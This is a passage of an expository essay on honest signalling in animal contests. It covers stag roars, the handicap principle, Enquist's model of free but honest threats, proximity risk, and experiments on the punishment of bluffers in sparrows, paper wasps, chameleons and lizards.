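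For example, one frog might normally call at 400 Hz and a larger one at 380 Hz. If both lower their calls by 10%, to 360 and 342 Hz, a listener will still rank their sizes correctly. If the smaller frog lowers its call by 10% and the larger by only 3%, they will call at 360 and 369 Hz, and the smaller frog will sound bigger. Researchers who measure pitch only in undisturbed frogs could therefore overestimate how well it reveals size in a contest. A frog's body constrains its pitch less firmly than the term "index" suggests.

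### Why has evolution not loosened the constraint?

Even if a stag cannot sound any larger than he does, his descendants might evolve to. Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2025), in *A general signalling theory*, object that a physical constraint is only a proximate explanation of honesty, which describes how an animal's body works now. An ultimate explanation would describe why evolution produced that body and has kept it. For stags, it would have to explain why natural selection has not given small ones longer throats, given how much they would gain by sounding large.

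The stag's anatomy makes this objection hard to dismiss. The ancestors of red deer had a larynx that sat higher in the throat. A biologist studying them could have called the length of the vocal tract an inescapable constraint, and would have been wrong, because their descendants evolved a larynx that drops to the breastbone. It may drop no further because no stag has ever been born with the anatomy for it, or because stags that had it left fewer offspring, since a longer throat interfered with breathing or swallowing.

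Számadó and colleagues say that the supposed physical constraints "remain untested", and that it is difficult, if not impossible, to tell an animal that cannot fake a signal from one that would lose more than it gained by faking it. They suggest that roars may be honest because stags in different condition face different trade-offs, and they extend this idea to all honest signals. The playback experiments show that stags respond to the resonances but not why the resonances remain reliable, so they do not resolve this objection.

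Researchers could test whether selection maintains the limit on vocal tract extension as a trade-off by finding out whether stags of equal body size differ in how far they can extend their tracts, whether they inherit the difference, and what else it affects. A trade-off would be more plausible if the stags with longer tracts did worse outside contests, and hard to defend if they had no other disadvantage.

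In *The evolution of index signals to avoid the cost of dishonesty*, Biernaskie, Grafen and Perry (2014) offered one account of how selection could maintain an index, a signal that is impossible to fake. They modelled how a signal grows and found that selection can favour a mechanism that ties the signal's size to the animal's quality, because growing too large a signal would harm the animal. On this account the constraint is itself an adaptation. The model connects "impossible to fake" and "too costly to fake", which biologists had tended to treat as competing explanations. Biernaskie and colleagues agree with Számadó and colleagues that the index is the proximate mechanism, but they take the cost of dishonesty as the ultimate explanation, whereas Számadó and colleagues insist on trade-offs.

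A later model removes the sharp boundary between signals naturally tied to quality and signals that burden the signaller. *A general model of biological signals, from cues to handicaps* (Biernaskie, Perry and Grafen, 2018) starts with a trait that already increases with quality for reasons unrelated to signalling. Each male has a best size for the trait, such as the best tail length for flying, and this size is larger for higher-quality males. Females then begin to prefer males with larger traits. The model concerns mate choice, but the same reasoning could apply to a rival judging an opponent.

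A male gains from seeming better than he is and loses by departing from his own best size. At equilibrium, males well above the minimum quality exaggerate by about:

exaggeration = λσ² ÷ β

λ is the benefit of seeming one unit better, σ is how far a male can depart from his best size before his fitness falls sharply, and β is how much the best size increases with each unit of quality. One extra unit of signal makes a male seem 1/β units better, which is worth λ/β. Its harm is the exaggeration so far divided by σ². Males stop exaggerating where the harm of an extra unit equals its benefit.

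Suppose λ, σ and β are all 1, so males exaggerate by about one unit. A weak male has a best size of 3 and signals at 4, while a strong male has a best size of 5 and signals at 6. If the weak male copies the strong one, his success with females rises about sevenfold, but he is three units above his best size instead of one, and the rest of his fitness falls to about a fiftieth, so he does better to signal honestly. Males exaggerate by two units when β is 0.5, but by only half a unit when β is 2. In the latter case, a weak male would have to depart so far from his best size that strong males can easily stand out.

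In Biernaskie and colleagues' 2018 model, a display can be honest without being impossible to fake, as long as the trait's best size increases with the animal's quality. A toad's croak could be honest because a voice far too deep for its body would do it more harm than good. But the model assumes that the relationship between quality and best size does not change, so it cannot explain why evolution has not weakened that relationship. Their 2014 model comes closer to explaining this, though neither model measures how a longer throat would affect a stag.

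The 2018 model also helps explain why it matters whether a physical limit is the same for every male. If it were, the best males would all reach it and their signals would be indistinguishable. A stag's breastbone limits the length of his vocal tract, but it does not have this effect because the maximum length depends on his size.

### Why resolve has no obvious index

Body size changes slowly and affects the sound of a call whether or not the caller wants it to. Resolve can change within minutes, as it did in the cuttlefish that mated between two contests. An index of resolve would have to change just as quickly, and an animal unwilling to fight would have to be unable to produce it.

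The vocal resonances that reveal size are poorly suited to signalling resolve. Charlton and Reby (2011), in *Context-Related Acoustic Variation in Male Fallow Deer (Dama dama) Groans*, found that the minimum spacing of a male's resonances varied little between situations compared with the differences between males. They concluded that the resonances are a stable cue to size and do not convey motivation.

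Pitch seemed a better candidate for a display that is hard to fake, because a higher-pitched roar may require more air pressure from the lungs and stronger muscular effort. Garcia and colleagues therefore expected it to indicate a more motivated and threatening opponent, but the stags in Richmond Park did not respond as if it did. Even if high pitch did require effort, it would show only that a stag was able and willing to roar hard, which is much safer than fighting.

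A high roaring rate is evidence of a stag's stamina, because an exhausted stag cannot roar quickly for long. It also shows that he was willing to spend that much energy, but not that he will risk an injury. A fit stag with no intention of fighting could still roar quickly and leave when his rival came closer.

*The Handicap Principle* explains that Enquist, in his work on threats in the 1980s, distinguished signals that depend on performance from those that depend on choice. His examples of performance were the calls of toads and stags, which he thought were reliable because the caller's size affects the call. Most displays of resolve depend on choice. A timid song sparrow is physically able to sing softly, and a cuttlefish that means to withdraw can darken his face. If these displays are reliable, it must be because of what happens to an animal that gives them without being prepared to fight.

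## How can a threat that is cheap to make be honest?

Biologists call a display that takes little effort to produce, such as the song sparrow's soft song, a conventional signal. Any individual could produce it, so its honesty depends on how receivers respond. For decades, however, the best-known theory of honest signalling held that a display is reliable only if it handicaps the signaller.

### The handicap principle

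Amotz Zahavi proposed this theory in 1975 to explain ornaments such as the peacock's train. He argued that such ornaments evolved because they harm a male's chances of survival, whereas Darwin had thought they evolved despite that harm. A male that survives with a burdensome train shows that he has strength to spare, since a weaker male could not bear the same burden. Zahavi later extended the argument to every kind of signal and called it the handicap principle. In 1997, he and Avishag Zahavi wrote that "in order to be reliable, signals have to be costly".

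On this view, an animal should believe a threat only if making it uses up something the sender cannot easily spare. A stag's roar would meet this condition because roaring is tiring, but a sparrow's soft song would not.

Zahavi's argument was verbal, and it remained controversial until Alan Grafen published a mathematical model in 1990 that he said confirmed it. In the model, males differ in quality, which females cannot see, and each male chooses how strongly to advertise. Számadó and colleagues give the formula for a male's fitness in Grafen's main example:

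fitness = pʳ × qᵃ

- *q* is the male's quality, a number between 0 and 1.
- *a* is how strongly he advertises.
- *p* is how much the female gives him in response.
- *r* is a constant that sets how much his reproductive success depends on that response.

The first part, pʳ, is the male's reproductive success, and the second, qᵃ, is his chance of surviving. Each extra unit of advertising multiplies that chance by *q*, so it leaves a male of quality 0.9 with 90% of his previous chance and a male of quality 0.5 with only half.

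Suppose *r* is 1, a female's response equals the quality she infers from the advertisement, and the poorest males, of quality 0.2, do not advertise. At the honest equilibrium, a male of quality 0.5 advertises at level 0.84 and a male of quality 0.8 at level 1.98. The table shows each male's fitness if he advertises honestly and if he copies the other.

| Male's real quality | Advertises as quality 0.5 | Advertises as quality 0.8 |
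|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.56 = 0.28 | 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 × 0.83 = 0.41 | 0.8 × 0.64 = 0.51 |

If the weaker male copies the stronger one, females respond to him 60% more favourably, but his chance of surviving falls from 56% to 25%, so he does better to be honest. The stronger male does too, because he loses much less by advertising at the higher level. Grafen concluded that any trait that signals quality must be a handicap.

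### What a bluffer stands to lose

The weaker male in this example stays honest because of the extra risk of dying he would take on by bluffing, not because both males give up some chance of surviving. He gets a response of 0.5 if he is honest and 0.8 if he bluffs, so bluffing benefits him only if his chance of surviving stays above 62.5% of what it would be if he were honest.

In a modified version of the model, every male who advertises at the level that fits his quality survives, but going above that level halves his chance of surviving. The weaker male's fitness is 0.5 if he is honest and 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 if he bluffs, so he still does better to be honest, even though honest signals carry no risk.

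A survival penalty that is the same for every male does not ensure honesty either, because it would never lead only the stronger males to give the stronger signal. If advertising at the higher level reduced every male's chance of surviving by 20%, both stronger and weaker males would do it, since 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, which is more than 0.5, and if it halved that chance, neither would do it.

Chisausky, Bergstrom and colleagues explain in *Honest signalling made simple* that honest signalling reduces males' survival in Grafen's model because of the particular formula he chose for survival. In later models, the harm from signalling rises steeply just above the honest level, and honest signals can do the signaller almost no harm.

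Honesty is also possible when displaying is equally risky for everyone, if some animals gain more from the response. Chisausky and colleagues give the example of nestlings begging for food. Begging may attract a predator whether the chick is hungry or full, but a hungry chick gains more from being fed, so the risk may be worth taking only if the chick is hungry. Rivals in a contest can differ in the same way, since a starving animal gains more than a well-fed one by winning food.

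### Costs or trade-offs?

Számadó and colleagues want biologists to stop explaining honesty by costs altogether and to use signalling trade-offs instead. A cost is a single effect of a signal, whereas a trade-off is a relationship between two effects, in which an animal can increase one only by reducing the other. In Grafen's formula, stronger advertising improves a male's reproductive success but reduces his chance of surviving. His fitness is highest where the product of the two is greatest, and a high-quality male reaches that point at a higher level of advertising than a low-quality one.

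Számadó and colleagues compare the fitness return on signalling to an exchange rate. A high-quality male gains more fitness from the same investment in signalling, so he invests more. If every male had the same exchange rate, the same signal would be best for all of them, and receivers would learn nothing from it.

To find out why a signal is honest, a researcher would need to know what a weak animal would gain and lose by exaggerating. Many researchers have instead measured how much energy a signal uses, but growing a leg also uses energy, and that doesn't make the leg a handicap. Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2023), in *The trade-offs of honest and dishonest signals*, cite studies suggesting that even the peacock's train does not make flying harder.

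Számadó and others tested the two theories on people in *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* (2022). They randomly assigned some players high or low quality, and these players could send a strong or weak signal to ask another player for a resource. For a high-quality player, the strong signal carried a fee, was free or earned a bonus. They separately varied whether players who switched from the weak signal to the strong one lost nothing, all lost the same amount, or lost more if they were low quality.

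Players signalled honestly when low-quality players lost more by switching signals, even if the strong signal earned high-quality players a bonus. Without that difference, charging players for the signal did not make them honest. This is good evidence against the claim that paying for a signal keeps it honest. But the experimenters chose the payoffs, so we cannot tell from the result which animal displays have similar ones.

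Chisausky and colleagues defend a narrower version of Zahavi's handicap hypothesis against Penn and Számadó's earlier critique, *The Handicap Principle*. In this version, signals are honest if they are costly to produce and cost more for the animals that receivers would do better to ignore. Chisausky and colleagues accept that honest signals without a cost refute Zahavi's broader principle, but they don't accept that the hypothesis is logically invalid. They argue that the potential loss from deception keeps signals honest whether the honest signal is costly or not, so the cost to an honest animal is a matter of degree.

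Fraser (2011), in *Costly signalling theories*, had already argued for a broad definition of costly signalling. Two influential books had excluded signals kept honest by the punishment of cheats, because such signals have no cost for honest senders and because the punishment itself needs an explanation. Fraser considers both reasons mistaken.

Both sides therefore agree that a weak animal stays honest if it would lose more than it would gain by bluffing. They disagree mainly about whether to call this costly signalling. Számadó and colleagues deny that the dispute is only about words, and they are right that measuring costs without benefits cannot explain honesty.

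The broader claim that trade-offs explain every honest signal is less informative than it seems. If strong and weak animals do best with different signals, they must in some sense face different trade-offs. *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* (Számadó, Zachar and colleagues, 2023) found that infinitely many different trade-offs could support an honest equilibrium. A biologist who knows that a trade-off exists therefore still doesn't know what a particular bluffer would lose. For a threat that takes little effort to make, the most likely penalty for bluffing is injury by an opponent.

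### Enquist's model of a free but honest threat

In 1985 Magnus Enquist showed that rivals could signal honestly even when the signal took no energy. *When honesty and cheating pay off* (Számadó, 2017) describes his model as a version of the Hawk-Dove game in which the animals display first. Each animal is either strong or weak, and a strong animal always beats a weak one. Each knows its own strength but not its rival's. Each chooses one of two displays, A or B, neither of which uses energy, and then decides whether to attack, flee, or wait and attack only if the other stays.

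In the honest strategy, strong animals show A and weak animals show B. Two animals fight if they give the same display. Otherwise, the one showing B leaves.

Suppose half the animals are strong and the prize is worth 4 points. In a fight between equals, each animal loses 1 point and has an even chance of winning the prize, so it gains 4 ÷ 2 − 1 = 1 point on average. A weak animal loses *D* points if a strong one attacks it. The table compares an honest weak animal with a weak bluffer when all the other animals are honest.

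| Weak animal's display | Opponent is strong | Opponent is weak | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| B (honest) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| A (bluff) | −*D* | 4 | 2 − *D*/2 |

A weak opponent leaves at once and the bluffer takes the whole prize, but a strong opponent mistakes the bluffer for an equal and attacks. On average, a bluffer gains 2 − *D*/2 points per contest and an honest weak animal gains 0.5, so honesty is better when *D* is greater than 3. If *D* is 5, a bluffer loses half a point per contest on average and bluffing cannot spread. If *D* is 2, a bluffer gains 1 point, twice as much as an honest weak animal.

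Strong animals must also do better by being honest. An honest strong animal earns 1 point against a strong opponent and 4 against a weak one, or 2.5 on average. If it shows B instead, it can still fight strong opponents and earn 1 point, but weak opponents now attack it as an equal instead of leaving. It beats them and takes the prize, but loses a small amount, *c*, in the fight. Its average is then 2.5 − *c*/2, so honesty is better whenever *c* is greater than zero.

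The published model gives the same threshold. Hurd (1997), in *Is Signalling of Fighting Ability Costlier for Weaker Individuals?*, restates Enquist's payoffs in a general form, in which bluffing fails if:

*D* − *C* > *V* ÷ 2

*V* is the value of the prize and *C* is what each animal loses in a fight between equals. With the numbers above, *D* − 1 must be greater than 2. Hurd's version also includes small losses for an animal that chases a fleeing opponent or waits while its opponent attacks, but these do not change the threshold. An animal must also gain on average from fighting an equal, so *V* ÷ 2 must be greater than *C*.

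The threshold is higher when strong animals are rare. If only one animal in five is strong, a bluffer seldom meets an opponent that can beat it, so fights must be much more dangerous to keep weak animals honest, with *D* greater than 12.

Strong animals in this model attack any animal that shows A, because a fight with an equal is worth 1 point on average and leaving is worth nothing. They cannot recognise bluffers and do not attack to punish them, so there is no need to explain why an animal would take the trouble to punish a cheat.

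Nothing about A makes it a better sign of strength than B. Hurd points out that the system would work just as well if strong animals showed B and weak animals showed A.

### When a bluffer can escape

Enquist's result depends on the bluffer being unable to escape unharmed. In the model, a weak animal that shows A still loses *D* if it tries to flee once a strong opponent attacks. If it could escape unharmed, it would score 0 against strong opponents and 4 against weak ones, averaging 2 points compared with 0.5 for an honest weak animal. Bluffing would then spread no matter how dangerous a fight would have been.

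Honesty is also harder to maintain when bluffers sometimes escape. *D* has to be greater than 6 if they escape half the time, and greater than 30 if they escape nine times in ten.

Hurd considers the assumption realistic for minor disputes. When two birds compete for a few seeds at a feeder, the harm from a single fast peck can outweigh the value of the food, and the peck may land before the other bird can move. The same peck would matter much less in a contest over a nest site. Threats over something that valuable would be honest only if the opponent could do serious damage at the first moment of attack, before the bluffer could leave.

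The best-studied bluffs occur where backing down seems fairly safe. A fiddler crab with a regrown claw can surrender before the fight turns dangerous. A newly moulted mantis shrimp that threatens and then flees when challenged loses its cavity, but it would also lose it by leaving without a threat. These examples fit the model but do not test it, because no one has compared the harm a bluffer risks with the value of the burrow or cavity.

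The animals in Enquist's model signal strength, but a similar argument can apply to resolve. Suppose two rivals are equally strong, and food is worth 10 points to a hungry animal and 2 to a well-fed one. Each loses 3 points if they fight. Hungry animals threaten, and well-fed animals do not. Two hungry animals fight, a well-fed animal leaves if a hungry one threatens it, and two well-fed animals decide who gets the food by chance.

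If half the animals are hungry, an honest well-fed animal earns 0.5 points on average. If it bluffs by threatening, it takes food worth 2 points from well-fed opponents but has to fight hungry ones. In each fight it loses 3 points and has an even chance of winning the food, for an average loss of 2 points. Bluffing therefore earns nothing on average, so honesty is better. Fighting takes the same number of points from both animals, but only a hungry one values the food enough to accept that loss.

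Escape would undermine this signal too, because a well-fed animal that could threaten and then leave unharmed would average 1 point, twice as much as an honest one. A threat that takes little effort can therefore be an honest signal of resolve only if making it puts the animal at risk.

### Threats within striking distance

An animal that threatens a rival by stepping towards it, or by raising its body and exposing a soft part, is easier to hurt if the rival attacks instead of retreating. Biologists call this extra risk a vulnerability cost. It differs from both the cost of producing a display and the retaliation that keeps a conventional signal honest.

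| What the animal loses | When it loses it | What the loss depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Production cost | Whenever it displays | The display and the animal's strength |
| Vulnerability cost | Only if the opponent attacks | The display, the animal's strength and the opponent's response |
| Harm from retaliation | Only if the opponent attacks | The animal's strength and the opponent's response |

Roaring tires a stag even if no other stag answers. By contrast, an animal that moves within reach of its rival loses nothing if the rival leaves, but is less likely to dodge a blow if the rival stays.

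In 2008 Számadó argued that some threats are more believable than others because they are made at close range, where the opponent can hit back. He calls this danger proximity risk. Barrett (2008), in *Featured Articles in this Month's Animal Behaviour*, summarises his model using the example of a person waving their fists. The threat is more frightening from someone face to face with you than from someone several metres away, because the nearer person could hit you and evidently accepts that you could hit back.

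Enquist's model shows why distance matters. Suppose a strong opponent does 10 points of harm to a bluffer it catches. A weak animal then does better by being honest if strong opponents catch more than 30% of bluffers. If they catch 60% of bluffers that threaten from within reach, those bluffers lose 1 point on average. If they catch only 10% of bluffers that threaten from several body lengths away, those bluffers gain 1.5 points on average, three times as much as honest weak animals.

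In Számadó's model, honest threats are evolutionarily stable within a certain range of distances between opponents, which he calls the honest striking distance. Somewhat farther apart, a mixture of honest and false threats can be stable. Farther still, threats are unreliable, and the model predicts that animals will neither make nor respond to them.

The distance at which a threat is credible depends on how a species fights. Giraffes stand beside each other and swing their heads, so a giraffe can make a credible threat only when it is close enough to land a blow. An animal that fights by charging can reach its rival from much farther away, so its threats can be credible at a greater distance. Longer weapons also increase this distance.

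Barrett concludes that a weak animal unwilling to do damage cannot make a credible threat at close range. The model supports a weaker conclusion, that such an animal could come close but would usually be worse off for doing so. A starving animal might accept the danger even if it would probably lose. Approaching a rival is therefore better evidence of resolve than of fighting ability.

Song sparrows fit this account fairly well. Males that came closer to the loudspeaker were more likely to attack the stuffed rival, although it could not hurt them. A rival can hear a soft song only from fairly close by, so any danger in singing softly may come from the singer's position rather than from the song itself.

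Számadó supported his model with published descriptions of where and how animals threaten. A stronger test would compare threats made at different distances within one species. If proximity keeps threats honest, animals that threaten at close range should be more likely than those farther away to attack an opponent that stays, and their opponents should be more likely to leave. Researchers would also need to record, for each distance, how often an animal that threatens and then retreats gets injured by its opponent.

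### How such a signal could begin

An honest signal can be stable but unlikely to evolve. Hamblin and Hurd, and later Helgesen and colleagues, simulated populations playing Enquist's game and found no honest signalling when the populations began with random behaviour. In 2017 Számadó ran new simulations to find out why. Populations that began with a random mix of 36 strategies mostly ended without signalling. Honest signalling was among the most common outcomes when he began instead with eight strategies he and a colleague had used before.

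Those eight strategies already included the honest ones, so the simulations show that honesty can become established once it is present, but not how it first appears. Számadó argues that a random start is unrealistic, because threats probably developed from movements that already predicted an attack. An animal must open its jaws before biting, for example, so a rival that leaves when it sees them open may avoid being bitten. On this account, receivers respond to the movement before it becomes a signal, and the sender is already close enough to attack.

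The size of the penalty for bluffing also matters. In some of Helgesen and colleagues' settings, the prize was worth 100 points, and a weak animal lost 15 points in a fight with another weak one and 50 in a fight with a strong one. If half the animals are strong, Enquist's condition requires that second loss to be more than 65 points, so weak animals in those settings would have gained by bluffing. In other settings the loss was 70 points, only just above the threshold. Unsurprisingly, honest signalling rarely evolved under these conditions.

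### Why a threat of strength should be cheap

According to the handicap principle, a threat would be more reliable if it were costly to produce. Hurd tested this by adding a production cost, *H*, to display A in his version of Enquist's model. He found that even a modest cost could stop strong animals from using the display.

In the earlier example, an honest strong animal earned 2.5 points on average. It now earns 2.5 − *H*, because it loses *H* points each time it displays A. If it shows the free signal B and fights everyone, it earns 2.5 − *c*/2, where *c* is what it loses in beating a weak opponent. Strong animals therefore abandon A once *H* is greater than *c*/2. If *c* is 0.4, they abandon it once *H* exceeds 0.2. Displaying A makes weak opponents leave, but this saves strong animals very little because they could have won those contests by force.

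A weak animal gains more by avoiding fights, because strong opponents can badly hurt it. Hurd therefore found that a display that handicaps the signaller could be stable as a signal of *weakness*. Suppose that weak animals lose 0.3 points by showing A, that strong animals lose nothing by showing B, and that a strong opponent does 6 points of harm. An honest weak animal earns 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 points on average. If it shows B instead, strong opponents attack it as an equal, and it loses 1 point on average. It does better to show A, which is the opposite of what the handicap principle predicts.

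Animals may seldom need such a signal in practice. Hurd notes that none of them would use the costly display if they had another free one, and a weak animal can often just leave to show that it will not fight. The more useful prediction is that a signal of strength should cost strong animals very little.

This conclusion differs from Grafen's because a strong animal whose threat fails can still fight for the prize and win, whereas a high-quality male in Grafen's model depends on the female's response to his advertisement. Hurd argues that models in which one animal signals and the other only responds describe mate choice better than they describe contests, where both animals often display.

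Hurd's limit depends on how much a strong animal loses in beating a weak one, so red deer need not contradict it, even though roaring is tiring and stags that roar faster tend to be better fighters. When stags lock antlers, even the winner may be injured, so a strong stag could gain a good deal by making a rival leave. If a strong animal lost 3 points in beating a weak rival, instead of 0.4, it would accept losing up to 1.5 points to make the display. Fast roaring also depends on stamina, whereas any of Hurd's animals can show A.

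Hurd's model applies better to plumage badges, patches of colour that indicate a bird's fighting ability. Birds show their badges all the time, so both rivals in a contest display at once, as in the model. If a badge takes few resources to grow, a weak bird with a strong bird's badge should suffer when strong rivals treat it as an equal and attack.

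## Do opponents punish false displays?

Plumage badges belong to a wider group of markings called badges of status, which also occur in some insects. The black marks on a paper wasp's face make up less than 1% of the black on its body (Webster, Ligon and Leighton 2018, *Social costs are an underappreciated force for honest signalling in animal aggregations*), so even a weak wasp could probably grow them. The leading explanation for why such badges are reliable is how opponents treat an animal with a false badge.

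*Plumage colouration as a signal of social status* points out that a link between badge and rank does not show that rivals pay attention to the badge. The same problem applies to bullfrog calls. Animals that know each other may also ignore badges. Golden-crowned sparrows, for example, use crown colour to settle disputes with strangers but rely on memory with familiar birds. To find out what a false badge does, researchers have to create one and see how other animals react.

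### Harris's sparrows with dyed feathers

In the 1970s, Sievert Rohwer dyed the heads and bibs of pale, low-ranking Harris's sparrows to make them look like high-ranking ones. According to Stanford University's *Bird Badges*, undyed first-year birds at first avoided first-year birds that Rohwer had dyed to look like adults, and the dyed birds then began to dominate them. But established high-ranking birds kept challenging the dyed birds, many of which did not rise in rank.

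The dyed birds may have failed because they still behaved like subordinates. In 1978 Rohwer and Frank Rohwer tested this by giving some low-ranking birds dye, some testosterone (which made them more aggressive) and some both. Other birds attacked those given only dye and did not defer to those given only testosterone. Only the birds given both, which looked and acted dominant, rose in rank.

These experiments had a serious flaw. Rohwer put the altered birds back into existing flocks, where other birds may have recognised them and remembered their old rank. A dominant bird that attacked a dyed one might simply have been attacking a subordinate it knew, whose appearance no longer matched its rank.

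A dyed sparrow also bluffs poorly, because it has no reason to think it looks different and keeps retreating from the same birds as before. A newly moulted mantis shrimp, by contrast, threatens small intruders and flees from large ones. Experiments with dye or paint may therefore overstate how much opponents punish animals that bluff selectively.

### The house sparrow's bib

For many years, the black bib of the male house sparrow was the textbook example of a badge. Sánchez-Tójar, Nakagawa and colleagues (2018), in *Meta-analysis challenges a textbook example of status signalling and demonstrates publication bias*, combined 13 published studies with six unpublished ones to test whether males with larger bibs rank higher. Where they could obtain the original records of who beat whom, they recalculated the ranks using a single method.

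The average correlation between bib size and rank was about 0.23, with a plausible range from roughly zero to 0.42. At 0.23, bib size would account for about 5% of the variation in rank. Published studies averaged about 0.39, while unpublished ones averaged close to zero. Published results had also weakened over time, and recent ones were on average indistinguishable from zero.

Journals and researchers may have favoured positive results, although some of the unpublished data came from projects in which nobody had tested the link between bib and rank. Small samples made the problem worse, as half of the estimates came from groups of six birds or fewer. If the true correlation were 0.20, the published tests would have detected it only about 8.5% of the time, so many of the positive results probably exaggerated the effect.

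The bib could still matter in some populations or between strangers, even though the average link between bib size and rank is weak. But Sánchez-Tójar and colleagues found no reliable difference in that link between seasons or between all-male and mixed flocks. Only two studies had altered the bib experimentally, and both were inconclusive. If bib size barely predicts rank, there is little honest signalling in house sparrows for punishment to explain.

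The link between plumage badges and dominance may also be doubtful in other species. An earlier meta-analysis found this link across many birds, but it included no unpublished data, and in house sparrows the link was absent from the unpublished data.

### Paper wasps with painted faces

The best evidence that opponents punish bluffers comes from the paper wasp *Polistes dominulus*. In spring, several queens may start a nest together, and they fight over which will do most of the breeding. The black markings on dominant queens' faces tend to be more "broken", a measure that combines the number of spots with the waviness of their edges, according to Science News' *Paper wasps object to dishonest face spots*. Elizabeth Tibbetts, who has led much of this research, compares the pattern to a karate belt in *Paper wasps punish peers for misrepresenting their might* (2010), a University of Michigan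 press release.

Tibbetts and Dale (2004), in *A socially enforced signal of quality in a paper wasp*, changed the faces of some wasps with model-aeroplane paint and staged contests between wasps that had never met. Winners were more aggressive toward losers with altered faces than toward losers whose paint preserved their natural pattern. Memory of an old rank could not explain the attacks, because the contestants were strangers. It was less clear how a wasp could tell that a stranger's face was false.

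Tibbetts and Izzo (2010), in *Social Punishment of Dishonest Signalers Caused by Mismatch between Signal and Behavior*, therefore altered face and behaviour separately. They painted some queens' faces to look like those of the top quarter of the population. To make some queens behave more dominantly, they gave them six doses of methoprene, a chemical that mimics one of the wasps' hormones. In an earlier experiment, queens treated this way had dominated their rivals in 70% of trials. Queens whose faces were not altered still received paint that left their pattern unchanged, and queens not given methoprene received the solvent alone.

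Each queen then spent two hours with an untreated stranger of almost the same weight, collected at least 5 km away. An observer who did not know the treatments counted mounts, bites and grapples. There were 81 trials, about 20 for each combination.

| Face | Behaviour | Aggression received | Dominance between the two wasps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Low | Stable |
| Stronger | Unchanged | Highest | More likely to switch after one had submitted |
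| Unchanged | More dominant | Low | More likely to remain unsettled |
| Stronger | More dominant | Low | Stable |

Only queens with a strong face and weak behaviour received extra aggression. Rivals often refused to submit to queens with a plain face and dominant behaviour. Queens that both looked and acted strong had neither problem, although their faces were just as false as those of the queens that looked strong but behaved weakly.

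The difference in aggression is convincing overall (P = 0.013) but less so for particular pairs of treatments. The bluffers differed from the queens with unchanged face and behaviour at P = 0.015, and from the queens with both altered at P = 0.035. Neither difference would remain significant after a strict correction for comparing all six possible pairs.

The extra attacks also matter only if they harm the bluffer's prospects. Tibbetts and Izzo did not measure how many offspring the queens later produced, but rank largely determines which queen breeds. Webster and colleagues also cite later work in which wasps that bluffed with painted faces had lower levels of juvenile hormone after contests. This hormone is associated with dominance, so a failed bluff might make a wasp less able to compete in later contests.

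Researchers have also questioned whether the wasps' faces are badges at all, and Sánchez-Tójar and colleagues list several of these challenges. *Geographic Variation in the Status Signals of Polistes dominulus Paper Wasps* compared six populations and found that their facial patterns differed substantially. The queens in the 2010 experiment all came from around Ann Arbor, Michigan, so the results may not hold elsewhere.

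In the same comparison, wasps with a common parasite had less broken facial patterns. The pattern was also related to temperature and body size, which suggests that conditions during growth help determine it. If sickly larvae cannot easily develop a face that signals strength, the badge would be partly honest even if rivals never punished bluffers.

### Punishing a bluffer or testing a rival

Webster and colleagues distinguish two ways in which opponents could make bluffing unprofitable. Under the incongruence hypothesis, animals notice that a rival's display does not match its real ability or motivation and attack it for that reason. Under the king-of-the-hill hypothesis, as in Enquist's model, they attack any rival that displays high rank, whether or not it is bluffing. Only strong animals can cope with these attacks, so only they benefit from the display.

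The evidence from Harris's sparrows fits either hypothesis. Birds with similar badges often fight each other, perhaps because the badges do not show which is stronger. A pale bird whose badge has been dyed dark looks like the strongest birds in the flock, so they may test it just as they test each other.

The wasp results are more informative. Queens that looked strong but acted weak received extra aggression. Queens that both looked and acted strong did not, so rivals were not attacking every strong face. They were not attacking every mismatch either, since queens that looked weak but acted strong received no extra aggression. Tibbetts and Izzo still count the treatment of these last queens as punishment, because a dominant wasp has more trouble securing her rank when rivals will not submit. That stretches the word, since refusing to submit is not an attack.

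A simpler rule might account for all four results without requiring wasps to recognise deception or object to it. A wasp may keep attacking as long as it seems to have a chance of winning. It soon gives up against a strong-faced rival that hits back. If a strong-faced rival behaves weakly, the face discourages the wasp but the behaviour encourages it, so the contest lasts longer and the bluffer receives more bites.

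Attacks that continue after a bluffer has submitted would be better evidence of punishment in the strict sense, because the winner no longer has any reason to test its opponent. In the trials with unaltered queens, one wasp submitted after an average of 46 minutes, leaving more than an hour of observation. Researchers could compare how much aggression honest and bluffing losers receive in that time, but the published totals for the 2010 experiment do not separate aggression before submission from aggression after it.

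In red-backed fairy-wrens, an Australian species, ordinary testing by rivals may be enough to keep plumage honest. Some males breed in red and black plumage and others in dull brown. Webster and colleagues describe experiments in which simulated territorial intruders with red and black plumage attracted much more aggression than brown ones, especially from red and black males. This aggression did not punish a false signal. When brown helpers gained a breeding position and researchers plucked some of their feathers, about half grew red or black replacements. Brown males therefore seem to be held back more by their social position than by the difficulty of producing the colour.

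### Colours that change during a contest

Unlike a wasp, whose face stays the same throughout its adult life, a veiled chameleon can change colour during a fight. It brightens when it is aggressive and darkens when it submits. In contests reported in 2016, Russell Ligon and Kevin McGraw manipulated this signal so that some animals looked bright or dark regardless of how they behaved. According to a summary by Webster and colleagues, who include Ligon, chameleons whose colour did not match their behaviour received more physical aggression than honest ones.

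This extends the evidence for punishment from signals of ability to signals of resolve, because a chameleon's brightness reflects how aggressive it is at that moment. Yet most chameleons in the same population signalled dishonestly at some point, so attacks on bluffers evidently do not make every individual honest in every contest. Unlike a wasp, a chameleon can change its signal in seconds, so it may bluff when the risk is low.

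Cooperatively breeding fish also react quickly to a false signal. *Real‐time social selection maintains honesty of a dynamic visual signal* reports that fish with an artificially darkened facial stripe received 2.6 times as much aggression as controls, and fish with an artificially paled stripe received 1.5 times as much. If the fish attacked only rivals that looked strong, one of these changes should have reduced aggression. Both increased it, which favours the incongruence hypothesis, although the fish might instead attack any companion that looks odd.

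A study of the Indian rock agama, a lizard whose males change colour within seconds of meeting a rival, shows how hard it is to infer punishment without creating bluffers. In *Dialogues in colour and behaviour*, Patro, Saravanan and colleagues (2025) placed 23 pairs of unfamiliar, similarly sized males together and filmed them for half an hour. Most males bobbed their heads and shuddered at each other. Eighteen of the 46 attacked and seven bit their opponent.

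Patro and colleagues then compared the real pairs of males with 1,000 random re-pairings of the same animals. Real opponents were more alike than random ones in how often they shuddered and in how strongly the yellow on their backs stood out. They were also more alike in head-bobbing, but this difference fell just short of significance. They were no more alike in the orange on their sides.

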